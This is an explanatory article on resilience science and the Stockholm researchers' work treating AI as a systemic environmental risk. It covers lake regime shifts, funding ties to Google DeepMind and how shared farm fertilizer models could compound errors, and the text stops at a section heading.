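# AI as a systemic risk in resilience and sustainability science

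## Resilience, regime shifts and systemic risk: the ideas behind the analysis

Resilience science studies how ecosystems, and the societies that live off them, respond to sudden shocks and slow pressure. It grew out of ecology in the 1970s. Two of its main centres today are in Stockholm: the Stockholm Resilience Centre at Stockholm University and the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Researchers at both study what happens when artificial intelligence, software that learns from data, begins to guide how people farm, fish, log, run infrastructure and argue in public. They also ask whether the systems it enters become worse at coping with a drought, a disease or a network failure. They call this possibility a systemic risk, a term they share with researchers who study finance, trade and other tightly connected systems.

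The vocabulary is older than the interest in AI, and most of it came from people studying lakes, forests and fish stocks. A shallow lake is still the easiest example to learn it from.

### A clear lake turns turbid

A shallow lake in its natural condition usually has clear water and dense underwater plants. If the farms and towns around it send a little more phosphorus into it every year, the lake shows almost no visible change for a long time. Then, at some level of nutrients, the water abruptly turns murky with algae and the plants mostly disappear. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains why the change comes so late and so fast.

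The plants keep the water clear. They take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, hold down the sediment, and shelter *Daphnia*, the water fleas that graze on algae, from fish. Clear water in turn lets light reach the plants. Without plants, fish eat the exposed *Daphnia*, algae multiply, and fish rooting in the mud for food stir up sediment that blocks the light that plants need. Over a range of nutrient levels, the same lake can therefore be clear or murky, depending on its history.

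For the plants to return, nutrients therefore have to fall well below the level at which the plants vanished, an effect ecologists call hysteresis. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its underwater vegetation in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose, and recovered it only in the 1990s, after a long reduction in the phosphorus load. Temporarily removing much of the fish stock is sometimes a shortcut; Scheffer (2001) reports in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that it can often tip a turbid lake back to a stable clear state.

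A regime shift is a large, abrupt and persistent change in how an ecosystem is structured and works. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) point out that a tiny further change in conditions can set off a large shift in a system that has reached its threshold. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973), the paper from which the field takes its idea of resilience, describes an ancient case. A small crater lake in Italy stayed unproductive while the land around it went from steppe to grassland to forest. The whole lake changed around 171 BC, when Roman builders laid the Via Cassia nearby and slightly altered the drainage.

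Ecologists often draw this as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for clear water and one for turbid. The ball is the lake's current state, which storms and hard winters push around. Nutrients change the landscape itself. As they build up, the clear-water valley shrinks while the ball stays at the bottom, until a push that the lake would once have absorbed carries the ball over the ridge.

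The phosphorus stored in the sediment and the use of the surrounding land are slow variables, which change over years or decades and determine how close the lake is to the ridge. Water clarity and this season's catch are fast variables. Managers usually watch these, but they can look healthy almost until the shift. Lake Apopka in Florida had grown more vulnerable for years as farming changed its watershed. In 1947 a hurricane wiped out its water plants, and water quality collapsed. The hurricane probably was the trigger, but Scheffer and colleagues argue that focusing on such triggers misdirects management, because people can monitor and change land use and nutrient stocks but can't control hurricanes.

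According to the same review, regime shifts are hard to prove. An abrupt change does not establish that a system has two stable states, because some systems respond steeply to gradual pressure and would retrace the same path if the pressure eased. Finding a self-reinforcing loop is not enough either, since the loop may be too weak. The best cases combine repeated shifts, field evidence for the loops and a model that reproduces both, although a single-equation model is enough to show the effect in principle. Capon et al. (2015) later reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems whose titles and keywords used terms for sudden or non-linear change. The sample leaned towards finding such change, yet they found little empirical evidence of regime shifts. The main exceptions were shallow lakes in temperate climates, the textbook example, so a claim that farmland or a forest will behave in the same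 way needs its own evidence.

### Two meanings of resilience

In the landscape with two valleys, one can measure how quickly the ball rolls back after a push, or how hard a push it takes to get the ball over the ridge. Holling, then at the University of British Columbia, thought ecologists had inherited the habit of measuring the speed of return from physics and engineering, where it suits a device that does one job under predictable conditions. He called the first property stability, the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He called the second property resilience, the ability to absorb change and still persist, with the relationships among the parts intact.

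A system can be resilient without being stable. In the forests of eastern Canada, the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that feeds on conifers, is very rare for decades at a time. When a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of balsam fir, the budworm multiplies beyond its predators' control and kills fir over large areas. Spruce and birch suffer less and grow into space that fir would otherwise take, while young fir grows back underneath. By the time Holling wrote, there had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. The budworm's numbers swing wildly, so the system is unstable, but according to Holling these swings keep the budworm and all three kinds of tree in the forest.

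Lake Michigan's trout followed the opposite pattern. Fishers landed around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout was nearly extinct there. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, which had spread through the Great Lakes after the construction of the Welland Canal, though lampreys were still few when the trout collapsed. In Holling's view, decades of harvesting near the maximum had used up the population's capacity to absorb further losses, so some other shock would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. Nobody can rerun the lake's history to check that, but several other Great Lakes species also collapsed suddenly after sustained harvesting, which makes bad luck alone a poor explanation.

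Two decades later, Holling (1996) returned to the distinction in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* and gave the two concepts the names still used today. Engineering resilience is how quickly a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance, and ecological resilience is how much disturbance it can take before its structure changes. Which one matters depends on whether the system has more than one stable state. If it has only one, it will always come back, so the natural thing to measure is how long that takes. If it has two, a manager can learn very little about how it will respond to a large disturbance from how quickly it recovers from small ones.

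Cattle ranching can make African grassland more productive but less resilient to drought. Wild herds grazed these lands hard and then moved on, and this intermittent grazing maintained a mixture of deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers instead stock cattle at a steady, moderate level, and the productive grasses displace the deep-rooted ones. The land yields more in the short term and looks well managed until a drought arrives that the old mixture would have survived. Woody shrubs can then take over.

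Holling went further and argued that reducing a living system's variability inevitably reduces its resilience. The evidence for this general claim is weaker. It includes a comparison of the range of body temperatures that animals can survive, which is about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded aquatic animals and 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. These groups differ in many other respects, so the comparison cannot establish a law. Holling also conceded that birds and mammals have flourished with tight regulation, so losing tolerance need not be fatal as long as the regulation works.

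The field adopted the ecological meaning of resilience largely because its members worked on fisheries, forests and rangelands, where they had seen systems flip from one state to another. Later definitions allowed for more change. In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social-Ecological Systems* (2004), Brian Walker and colleagues defined resilience as the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and reorganize while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. Resilience in this sense is not always desirable, since a turbid lake may be extremely resilient and therefore expensive to clean up.

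### People as part of the system

The field's basic unit is the social-ecological system, which combines people, their institutions and technology, and the ecosystems they depend on. Nobody can explain the phosphorus in the lake, for example, without considering farmers, sewage works, fishing rules and the price of fertilizer. Folke, Biggs and colleagues (2016), in *Social-ecological resilience and biosphere-based sustainability science*, treat such systems as complex and adaptive, meaning that the parts keep adjusting to one another and the resulting overall pattern changes the conditions for further adjustment. They also warn that success in controlling a narrow set of quantities can backfire, because protecting one goal against known threats may weaken general resilience, the capacity to deal with unforeseen events.

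Redundancy helps maintain general resilience. A system has redundancy when several elements can perform the same function, so that one can replace another. On Caribbean coral reefs, for example, fish and sea urchins both grazed on the algae that compete with coral. Fishing thinned out the fish, and urchins increased in their place. Scheffer and colleagues recount that when a hurricane smashed the reefs in 1981, urchins still kept the algae down and coral began to recolonize. A disease then killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the reefs because too few other grazers were left. Having two grazers helps more if the same disease or fishing fleet does not hit both, a property called response diversity.

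Resilience researchers also use a general model called the adaptive cycle. A system slowly accumulates biomass, nutrients or capital and becomes more tightly organized. A disturbance then suddenly releases what has built up, and the system reorganizes, at which point new arrangements can take hold. The budworm forest goes through something like this every few decades, and researchers apply the model more loosely to industries and government agencies.

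### Systemic risk

A regime shift happens within a system when it crosses a threshold, whereas systemic risk concerns connections and has a separate literature. *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk* (2015), a review by the Princeton sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues, draws on cases from trade, finance, infrastructure, climate change and public health. Centeno et al. define the global system as the tightly coupled interactions that keep information, capital, goods, services and people moving, and they trace a new kind of fragility to this connectedness. The other usual reference is a 2013 *Nature* article on globally networked risks by Dirk Helbing, a researcher on complex systems. In *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) cite both for a short definition that the work on AI relies on, which is that systemic risks arise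 from networked interactions in complex systems. They are worried about disruptions that can spread from one part of a system to the next.

An imaginary version of the lake shows how systemic risk differs from other kinds of risk. A pump failure at the sewage works upstream is an accident in one component, and the harm stops when engineers replace the pump. A flood that washes a decade's worth of fertilizer into the water is a large risk, but it would be just as large if the lake were connected to nothing else. Suppose instead that every farm in the region follows the same advisory service, which recommends slightly too much fertilizer. Each farm's error is small, but dozens of lakes move towards their thresholds together. When they turn, towns lose drinking water and fisheries close in the same few years, with no healthy lake nearby to make up the loss. The harm comes from the connections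 and from what the farms have in common, so an inspection of any single farm would miss it.

The Icelandic volcano that erupted in 2010 is a real example of how disruption spreads. Its ash grounded flights over Europe for six days, and according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* (2016) with Centeno, the effects reached businesses as different as fashion houses and electronics companies. Long-distance connections are not new. Princeton University's *Global Systemic Risk* (2022), a set of slides from the research group to which Centeno belongs, identifies the new features as the degree of interdependence, the speed and scale of interactions, and tight coupling, which leaves little slack between parts.

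This makes systemic risk hard to measure. Risk is commonly expressed as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and for systemic risk both depend on interactions that few people have mapped. Galaz and colleagues call many of the risks they discuss tentative and hard to quantify. They also use the term "systemic risk" more broadly than they define it. Their list includes unequal access to farm technology, which is a serious problem of distribution but need not spread through a network.

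### Why the analysis starts from the biosphere

Folke and colleagues see the economy as part of society and society as part of the biosphere, the thin layer of the planet where life exists, so damage to the biosphere harms what society and the economy depend on. They call the research programme built on this view biosphere-based sustainability science. They reject the common model of sustainable development, which has economic, social and environmental pillars that are usually treated as equals.

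In *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere*, Folke, Polasky and colleagues (2021) report that human activity has directly altered more than 75 percent of the Earth's ice-free land, and that people directly influence close to 90 percent of plant growth on land. They worry that people have simplified these landscapes to make them efficient, and made them less resilient in the process. A technology that changes how people manage land therefore affects ecosystems across much of the planet, and these ecosystems are already weakened.

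This is why the analysis starts with what keeps a farm landscape, a forest or a fishery going, and only then turns to what an algorithm changes. That order may look odd to computer scientists. Galaz and colleagues leave aside AI's electricity use and carbon footprint because, they say, others already study these direct effects. Someone could accept the starting point, that every economy depends on living systems, and still doubt that algorithms do much to degrade them. Galaz and colleagues acknowledge that AI's effect on land use and forest cover will be difficult to isolate, because both change for many reasons unrelated to technology.

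### Which AI

The 2021 paper uses "AI" to mean machine learning, including deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. It uses the phrase "AI and associated technologies" when the learning system is built into equipment, such as a self-steering tractor or a drone that recognizes what its camera sees. Most of the paper is about field sensors, robots, and software that predicts yields or recommends a treatment. It focuses more on the social and ecological effects of using machine learning than on the technique itself.

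That was in September 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Later work in the field adds language models, which produce text on request, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Evidence about the older systems does not automatically apply to the newer ones. A yield predictor affects an ecosystem by changing what a farmer does to a field, whereas a language model may affect it by changing what voters believe about the climate.

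## How Stockholm researchers came to study AI as a systemic risk

Victor Galaz, who led the 2021 paper on AI and systemic risk, is a political scientist whose interest in institutions led him to algorithms. He works at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and the Beijer Institute. In 2014 he published *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics: The Anthropocene Gap*. The Anthropocene is a name for the present period, in which human activity has become a main force shaping the planet. The gap is societies' failure to deal with the environmental problems that come with it. Galaz studied this failure through planetary boundaries (estimated limits for keeping the Earth system stable), new infectious diseases, financial markets, and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate).

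In Earth System Governance's notice of the book, he described its subject as the challenge that environmental change and new technologies pose to political institutions. He did not mean it as a book about climate policy or green technology. He wanted institutions that were sturdy enough to handle complex problems but could still experiment safely and keep learning. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Will technology save the day* (2014), he treated technology as a source of both new environmental risks and new ways for people to act together. He has held both views since, though he has not always given them equal weight.

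### The Biosphere Code

Galaz turned to algorithms the following year. He spent six months working with a group of ecologists, philosophers, artists, hackers, game developers and entrepreneurs on the Biosphere Code, a manifesto of seven principles for algorithms that affect the environment. They released it in autumn 2015. Galaz explained in Vice's *We Need to Control Our Algorithms Before They Destroy the Environment* that the group was inspired by the Oxford Principles of 2009, a written set of values for geoengineering that had started a wider debate.

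Several of the principles would fit any code of professional ethics: developers should think about the effects of what they build, share benefits and risks fairly, and collect data openly. Two are closer to resilience science. The first is that algorithms should be easy for people to reprogram when something unexpected happens. The second is that people should use algorithms in ways that help society cope with shocks, including shocks caused by errors in other algorithms.

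Galaz gave a hypothetical example from finance, in which trading algorithms produce wrong data and the price of a crop crashes. Farmers in poorer countries then earn less per sack, so they farm their land more intensively to grow more. This damages the soil, though nobody intended it, and the trader may never learn that it happened. Galaz cited no documented case, but the example has the form of a systemic risk.

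Anders Sandberg, a contributor then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described a different danger in the Uehiro Centre's *Don't write evil algorithms*. Because many people share the same algorithms, he wrote, a flaw in one will affect many decisions in the same way, even when the people making those decisions think they are acting independently. This is the problem of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms built from the same parts.

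One reader complained under Sandberg's post that an elite had written the code without asking anyone poor or disadvantaged, and that banks and businesses could sign most of it and carry on as before. Sandberg defended the effort but thought people could write a far better set of principles, and called this one perhaps a "first crude stab". The reader had a point that the code would force little change, since it was a list of values and the group's stated aim was to get the topic discussed.

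### A machine to keep a place wild

In 2017 Galaz had a more specific proposal to respond to. The landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the environmental historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis asked whether a deep-learning system could look after a wild place without direct human involvement. Conservationists already used partly automated tools to reseed land and kill invasive species. Cantrell and co-authors imagined a system that went much further, which they called a "wildness creator". It would control equipment that could sense and alter the environment, strengthen nonhuman influences, counter every form of human influence, and learn for itself which strategies worked best.

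Inhabiting the Anthropocene's review *Designing Autonomy* (2017) compares this imaginary system with a driverless car. The car has a clear goal, getting from one place to another, and clear limits, such as staying on the road. A wild place has neither. If one species becomes very common, may the machine cull it? Should it protect rare species, keep common ones abundant, preserve a particular mix, or maximise what the ecosystem provides for people? Biologists can make a good case for each of these goals, and a system that pursued one would sometimes have to sacrifice another.

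Galaz and A. M. Mouazen replied with a letter titled *"New Wilderness" Requires Algorithmic Transparency*. They pointed out that choosing among such goals is a matter of values. If a designer has to decide what a forest is for, other people have good reason to want to see what the designer decided. Ellis, Cantrell and Martin answered in the same issue of the journal with *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness* (2017).

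The review also raises a problem that transparency would not solve. Fish populations under heavy fishing have evolved to mature at a different size and age. Species living under a wildness creator would presumably evolve in response to it too, and some might come to exploit its behaviour, while the system kept learning from them. Its designers could publish every line of code and still not know what it would be doing in fifty years. Nobody has built anything close to it, so this remains a thought experiment. Most of the systems in the later Stockholm work are less ambitious, and many of them exist.

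### The 2021 paper

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* grew largely out of two workshops in 2019. Princeton University hosted the first, on "human-machine-ecology", in January, and Sweden's consulate general in New York hosted the second in October. The paper has fifteen authors, including ecologists, members of the Princeton group on global systemic risk, agricultural researchers from the CGIAR network, Karen Levy from information science at Cornell, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an organisation concerned with threats to civilisation.

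Galaz and colleagues set out to connect fields whose researchers seldom read one another's work. They asked where AI is spreading, both geographically and across sectors that depend on living systems; what systemic risks could follow; how far existing ideas of "responsible AI" account for those risks; and what kinds of governance might reduce them. They collected data on 1,114 companies to answer the first question and relied mainly on existing literature for the rest, without attempting a systematic review.

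Galaz and colleagues argue that sensors, software and robots add more parts and links to farms, forests and fisheries, which are already complicated systems. People, machines and ecosystems then begin to affect one another in ways that nobody has studied much. The researchers group the possible results under four headings.

An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from certain people or groups. Galaz and colleagues describe three ways in which algorithmic bias could cause one. The training data may be poor, as they often are for small farms in poorer countries. A model built for a large industrial farm may give wrong advice on a small one. Or the model may work as designed, but its users may misinterpret it. Many farmers, for example, have used precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser in the hope of higher yields, although the purpose was to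 apply less. Regime shifts make these problems worse, since a model trained on data from a lake's clear years would be unreliable after the water became murky.

Large farms gain most from automation because they can spread the fixed cost over more land and save more on wages. Giving every farm the same tools would not necessarily fix this inequality. Seed and machinery companies are becoming data companies, and they could use what they learn about farmers to charge them different prices or tie them into bad contracts.

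*Cascading failures and external disruptions.* The more links a system has, the more routes a failure can take through it. Galaz and colleagues borrow the idea of the "normal accident", a failure that develops inside a complex system even when people manage each component properly. An attacker can also exploit the same links.

Holling's old argument about cattle ranchers, that efficiency can reduce resilience, also applies to automated farming. The new step is about incentives. Automation is most profitable on large farms, so investment in it could encourage farmers to make fields larger and landscapes simpler. Those landscapes would be more brittle even if every algorithm worked perfectly.

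These headings come from different fields. The concern with bias comes from research on policing and health care, the concern with access from studies of the digital divide, and normal accidents from the sociology of technology. Only the conflict between efficiency and resilience grew out of the ecology of lakes and rangelands. It is the most original part of the list and probably the hardest to test. The paper lists open questions after each risk, including whether adopting AI further simplifies farmland and forests at all, so in 2021 the claim that resilience researchers were best placed to make was still a hypothesis.

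An earlier version, the Beijer Institute discussion paper *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021) by Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, had a fifth heading on misinformation and disinformation. It defined the subject more widely, to include the information technologies people use to make sense of a changing planet and to act on it together. The journal article covers only ecosystems and the technical infrastructure for managing them. The narrower scope made it more coherent but weakened the argument somewhat, because a society that cannot agree on what is happening to a lake is unlikely to reduce the phosphorus in time. Researchers in Stockholm later studied climate misinformation separately.

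Both versions of the paper left AI's energy use to other research, which was sensible for a paper on farm sensors and forestry software. That exclusion became harder to maintain as models grew, and Galaz's next book included energy use.

### *Dark Machines*

*Dark Machines* (2025) is Galaz's fullest case for worry. It begins with the automation of ecosystems, then covers investment, cryptocurrency, machine-made misinformation and people's emotions about nature, and ends with what Galaz calls planetary responsible AI. He explained in the Beijer Institute's *New book* (2025) that he wrote it because he found the discussion of AI and sustainability "highly simplistic". He said people ignored power and politics, did not think in terms of systems, and left out the living planet.

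According to the Beijer Institute, the book explores why it is naive and dangerous to assume that digital technology will rescue societies from climate and environmental change, and why AI may instead bring more discrimination, inequality and misinformation. The harms now also include AI's use of energy and water, and convincing fake images and videos about the climate. Galaz thinks that technical fixes and self-regulation by companies will not be enough.

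He does not conclude that people should stop using AI, though. He presents a choice between letting AI speed up the loss of resilience and acting forcefully to redirect the technology. By the time the book appeared, he was already working with one of the largest AI companies to redirect it.

### A partnership with Google DeepMind

In January 2025 more than twenty scientists met in Stockholm to discuss how AI could help sustainability research. The Stockholm Resilience Centre ran the project with Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The centre's announcement a month later, *Humanity needs to scale up the good AI solutions for our planet* (2025), also promoted *Dark Machines*. Galaz called AI "a huge experiment" that could do amazing things or cause damage. Drew Purves, who works on nature and biodiversity at DeepMind, hoped AI could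 unite sustainability researchers as the Large Hadron Collider had united physicists.

The result was *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, which Galaz and Maria Schewenius edited and released in November 2025. It covers AI as a research method in eight areas, including oceans, freshwater, cities, interconnected shocks and collective decisions. The editors chose the areas, invited specialists to write about each, and used an AI model to help analyse more than 8,500 academic publications. Urban Systems Lab's invitation to the launch instead gives a figure of 5,600, the number of articles behind the report's chart of AI methods.

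Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues conclude that AI has vast potential for sustainability science and that using it responsibly is an urgent necessity. Their literature review supports only the narrower claim that researchers use AI a great deal. It found thousands of papers, but the number of papers doesn't show how much the science improved or whether anyone made a better decision because of it. The contributors judged AI's potential themselves, by grading it collectively. Many of them develop or apply AI methods, and the editors acknowledge that a different choice of authors or areas might have produced different results.

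The review did show which countries are underrepresented in this research. Across the papers, counting both the places studied and the affiliations of the first two authors, the United States appears 2,548 times and China 2,286 times. The Maldives, which rising seas threaten, appears twice. Tuvalu does not appear at all, and neither does Niger, whose population may double to 56 million by 2054. A model for farmers in Niger would therefore have to be based largely on research done elsewhere, which is how the 2021 paper predicted one form of bias would arise.

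The report has a chapter on sustainability risks and allocative harms, by Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance, Galaz and Schewenius. It begins with electronic waste, carbon emissions and water use, the direct effects that Galaz and colleagues set aside in 2021. It describes the same three kinds of bias in much the same words, and adds that language models can produce false facts and invented references. But it has no section on cascading failure or on the trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Segun and co-authors say that their list is not exhaustive, and using AI for research, such as counting birds, is different from using it to run a farm. Still, the two missing topics were the ones most closely related to systemic risk in the strict sense.

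### Who gets the credit

DeepMind was more involved in the report than some accounts suggest. The company paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and design. Two of its employees, Purves and Claudia van der Salm, are co-authors and helped write the chapter that explains AI methods. Van der Salm also worked with Galaz and others on the summary, conclusions and recommendations, and a third employee helped review the final version. Separately, both editors receive money from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. These details come from the report's unusually detailed statements on funding, competing interests and contributions.

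Other sources differ in which organisations they credit. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Seeing Earth through AI* (2025) names DeepMind as one of three organisations that launched the project. The report's abstract in the Potsdam catalogue calls it a collaboration among all three, as does the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *AI and tech*, an overview of the Centre's work. The editors' recommended citation names only the Stockholm and Potsdam institutes.

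The largest difference is in the press release, Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises* (2025). It describes the report as the work of the two institutes and quotes Purves as a contributor to two chapters, but its author list omits Purves and van der Salm. Google DeepMind is still among the numbered affiliations, though no listed author is affiliated with it. The funding note mentions the Beijer Institute and Google.org, but not DeepMind's payments. The report's home page lists all the authors.

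None of this shows that DeepMind altered a finding. But the message that the world must not miss this opportunity comes from the summary, which an employee of a company that sells AI helped with. Readers would have good reason to want to know this, but they would not learn it from the press release alone.

### From warning to promotion, and back

The Stockholm researchers criticized AI while also taking an interest in technology's benefits, and the dates do not support a history in which they became enthusiasts after accepting a technology company's money. Galaz wrote about the benefits of technology in 2014, and *Dark Machines* and the DeepMind project overlapped. In *AI for the Living Planet*, an October 2025 funding request, the Stockholm Resilience Centre warned that AI may generate new systemic risks and doubted that the many "AI for Climate" projects could grow fast enough to matter.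 It proposed a yearly independent assessment of AI in climate and sustainability work.

The 2021 paper is about AI that helps manage land and sea, while the 2025 report is about AI that helps scientists understand them. One can consistently fear the first and welcome the second, but only up to a point, because research tools turn into management tools. AI-assisted decision-making is one of the report's three broad themes. The Centre also takes part in a Swedish project that uses deep learning to analyse video of seabirds called guillemots, and is trying to use AI on data from a solar-powered sailing drone in the Baltic Sea. The drone sends an update on the ecosystem every ten minutes, and the Centre says that such methods can support decisions in real time. If a fisheries agency ever acted on those updates automatically, the 2021 questions about bias, cascades and resilience would apply in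 full, since the enthusiasm of 2025 does not rest on new evidence that settled them.

### A German assessment

The idea of AI as a systemic environmental risk has spread beyond Stockholm. In December 2025 Julian Schön, Lena Hoffmann and Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society, an association of computer scientists, published *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote it for a project, funded by Germany's federal research ministry, on systemic and existential risks. They draw on several sources, including the 2021 Stockholm paper and newer work on AI's indirect effects.

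Schön and colleagues define systemic environmental risks as harms to climate, biodiversity, freshwater and wider social-ecological systems that emerge across sectors. The harms come mainly from building AI into social, economic and physical infrastructure, and only secondarily from the resources AI consumes. They spread through feedbacks, and their effects are non-linear, unequal and potentially irreversible. Because this definition includes inequality, it covers unequal access to technology more easily than the 2021 definition did. Taken literally, however, the definition would exclude a failure that spread through a network and harmed everyone equally.

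Their framework has three levels. Structural conditions, such as concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and opaque technology, shape how companies develop AI. Amplification mechanisms then spread the harm. They include rebound effects, in which efficiency gains lead people to use more, and path dependencies, in which earlier investments make it hard to change course. The third level is the observable impacts, from depleted resources to lost local knowledge.

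An invented example shows how the levels connect. A few companies control the software that tells farmers in a dry region when to irrigate. The software saves water on each field, so farmers irrigate more fields, and their new pumps work only with that software. After twenty years, the groundwater is low and few people remember how to farm there without the software. An audit of the software's electricity use alone would miss these problems.

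Schön and colleagues based the framework on a narrative review, in which they selected and interpreted literature without a systematic protocol. Schön chose the sources, which were mostly in English. They also held interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with six experts, two each on agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They say the interviews illustrate the framework and cannot show how common any of the harms are. They focus on large deep-learning systems such as language models, rather than the farm and forestry tools of the 2021 paper.

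## Automated decisions in farming, forestry and fisheries

Very few farms are fully automated. Software usually takes over part of a decision that a farmer used to make alone, such as when to irrigate or how much fertilizer to spread. The choice of how much nitrogen fertilizer to put on maize is a useful example, because farmers make it every year and mistakes have effects beyond the farm. According to Houser's *Does adopting a nitrogen best management practice reduce nitrogen fertilizer rates?*, about half of the nitrogen that American farmers put on maize typically escapes into the environment. Nitrogen from Midwestern fields is the main cause of the "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, an area of water with too little oxygen for most sea life.

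### One decision, from leaf to harvest

The loop starts with sensing. A yield monitor on the combine harvester records how much grain each part of the field produced the previous autumn. In early summer, a satellite, a drone or a sensor on the tractor measures the light reflected by the leaves, since pale leaves often indicate a lack of nitrogen. Soil tests and weather records provide some of the remaining information.

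Software then predicts what the crop will need and what the soil will supply on its own. If, to use invented numbers, the crop needs 180 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and the soil will release 60, the software recommends adding the other 120. The software's developers, rather than anyone on the farm, have already chosen whether it should aim for the highest yield, the highest profit or the least pollution, and each goal leads to a different recommendation.

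The farmer can then accept the recommended 120, round it up for safety or ignore it. If the farmer accepts, a computer in the tractor reads a map of recommended rates and adjusts the flow of fertilizer as the tractor crosses the field. This is called variable-rate application. Some equipment works without a map by measuring the crop and setting the rate moments later, so the farmer only decides how to set it up and whether to switch it on.

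The crop takes up part of the nitrogen. Rain washes some of the rest into streams, and soil microbes turn some into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. At harvest the yield monitor runs again, and its data feed next year's prediction. The monitor measures only grain, so its data can show that 120 kilograms grew a good crop but not how much nitrogen reached the river.

Many farmers pay for sensors but never use the data to make decisions. In a 2016 survey of American maize growers, reported by the crop and soil science publisher Science Societies, 68 percent used a yield monitor but only 45 percent had a yield map made from the data.

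"Automated" can mean that a system carries out a task or that it decides what should be done. A self-steering tractor drives itself but does not decide how much nitrogen the field gets. A chatbot can recommend a plan for a whole season without carrying out any of it. Concerns about ecosystems are most serious where one system does both, because no one then checks the amount of nitrogen before it reaches the soil.

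### Where the errors come in

Galaz and colleagues warned in 2021 about poor training data, models used in places they don't suit, and users who misinterpret them. These problems arise in different parts of the loop and need different remedies.

Poor training data lead to poor predictions. Schön and colleagues interviewed two experts for their case study of agriculture and biodiversity. One, who runs a national biodiversity data service, said that volunteers in Germany count birds along roads and paths, so the resulting map reflects where the volunteers walked. Research projects collect better data, but usually only for a few years. The other expert, who works on food and water policy, expected the same problem in farming, because most of the data and training money goes to fairly wealthy farmers in wealthy countries. In the maize example, suppose that the data included few soils like this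 one, and the soil actually supplies 90 kilograms instead of the predicted 60. The farmer then spreads 30 kilograms too much, but the crop grows well, so the next round of yield data shows no sign of the mistake. Too little fertilizer would show up at harvest, so yield data alone are better for correcting underuse than overuse.

A model can also work where it was developed but fail elsewhere, a problem Galaz and colleagues call transfer context bias. They report that fairly simple models for monitoring forests and their stored carbon have already caused controversy for a similar reason. The clearest account comes from waste sorting, where an engineer who builds sorting robots told Schön and colleagues that a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby. A sorting line is far more controlled than a field, so the problem is unlikely to be milder in farming. Developers can reduce it by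 testing the model with local data and agronomists, but may struggle to recover the cost from small farms.

Galaz and colleagues illustrate the third error, misreading, with farmers who used precision equipment to apply more nitrogen. Their example closely resembles a passage in *Digital agriculture to design sustainable agricultural systems* (Basso and Antle, 2020), which makes the narrower claim that many farmers put extra nitrogen on the low-yielding parts of rain-fed fields, hoping to raise yields there. A yield map shows a poor patch, and the farmer concludes that it needs more nitrogen. If the patch is poor because the soil is thin and dry, the plants can't use the extra nitrogen and much of it leaches away. Basso and Antle cite no study of how many farmers do this.

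They attribute this only partly to the farmer. They also say that developers lacked the data and tools to turn complicated maps into the right action, and that fertilizer companies want to sell more fertilizer. A British agronomy manager quoted in CPM Magazine's *Re-thinking the why with variable rate N* says the original goal of variable-rate spreading was a better and more even crop, not lower fertilizer use, and that the total is often the same as with a flat rate and sometimes higher. A farmer who uses more fertilizer may therefore be using the equipment as the seller intended.

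Finally, a model can become inaccurate without anyone changing it, when the relationship it learned no longer holds. Computer scientists call this concept drift. If springs become wetter, rain carries off more nitrogen before the maize needs it, and a model fitted to twenty drier years will overestimate how much remains in the soil. Developers can handle slow drift by retraining the model on recent seasons. Retraining helps little after a regime shift, at least at first, because there are no data yet from the new state.

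### A thousand farms with the same mistake

Thirty kilograms of excess fertilizer on one field has little effect on the Gulf of Mexico. If a thousand farmers each use their own judgement, some will spread too much and others too little, and the errors partly cancel by the time the water reaches the river. If they all use a model that underestimates the fertility of their soils, the errors add up, as they did with the shared advisory service in the lake example, and a local mistake becomes systemic. An excess of 20 kilograms per hectare on a thousand farms of 100 hectares comes to 2,000 tonnes a year.

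Such a model could spread quickly because much of the machinery is already in use. The food policy expert told Schön and colleagues, as an offhand estimate, that John Deere's machines cover the Earth about every three days. An attack on a shared system, or an outage in it, could also affect many farms at once.

Even without a shared model, farmers do not choose nitrogen rates independently, and their errors probably already lean towards too much. Houser notes that Midwestern farmers commonly hire a local chemical business to recommend a nitrogen rate and spread it, and that these firms tend to recommend high rates, since they often sell the fertilizer too. Farmers also treat extra nitrogen as insurance. A shared model could improve on these practices, and its developer could correct it for every farm with one update. For that to happen, someone has to measure nitrogen in the water and send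 the results to the developer, since yield monitors do not collect this data.

### How far it has gone on farms

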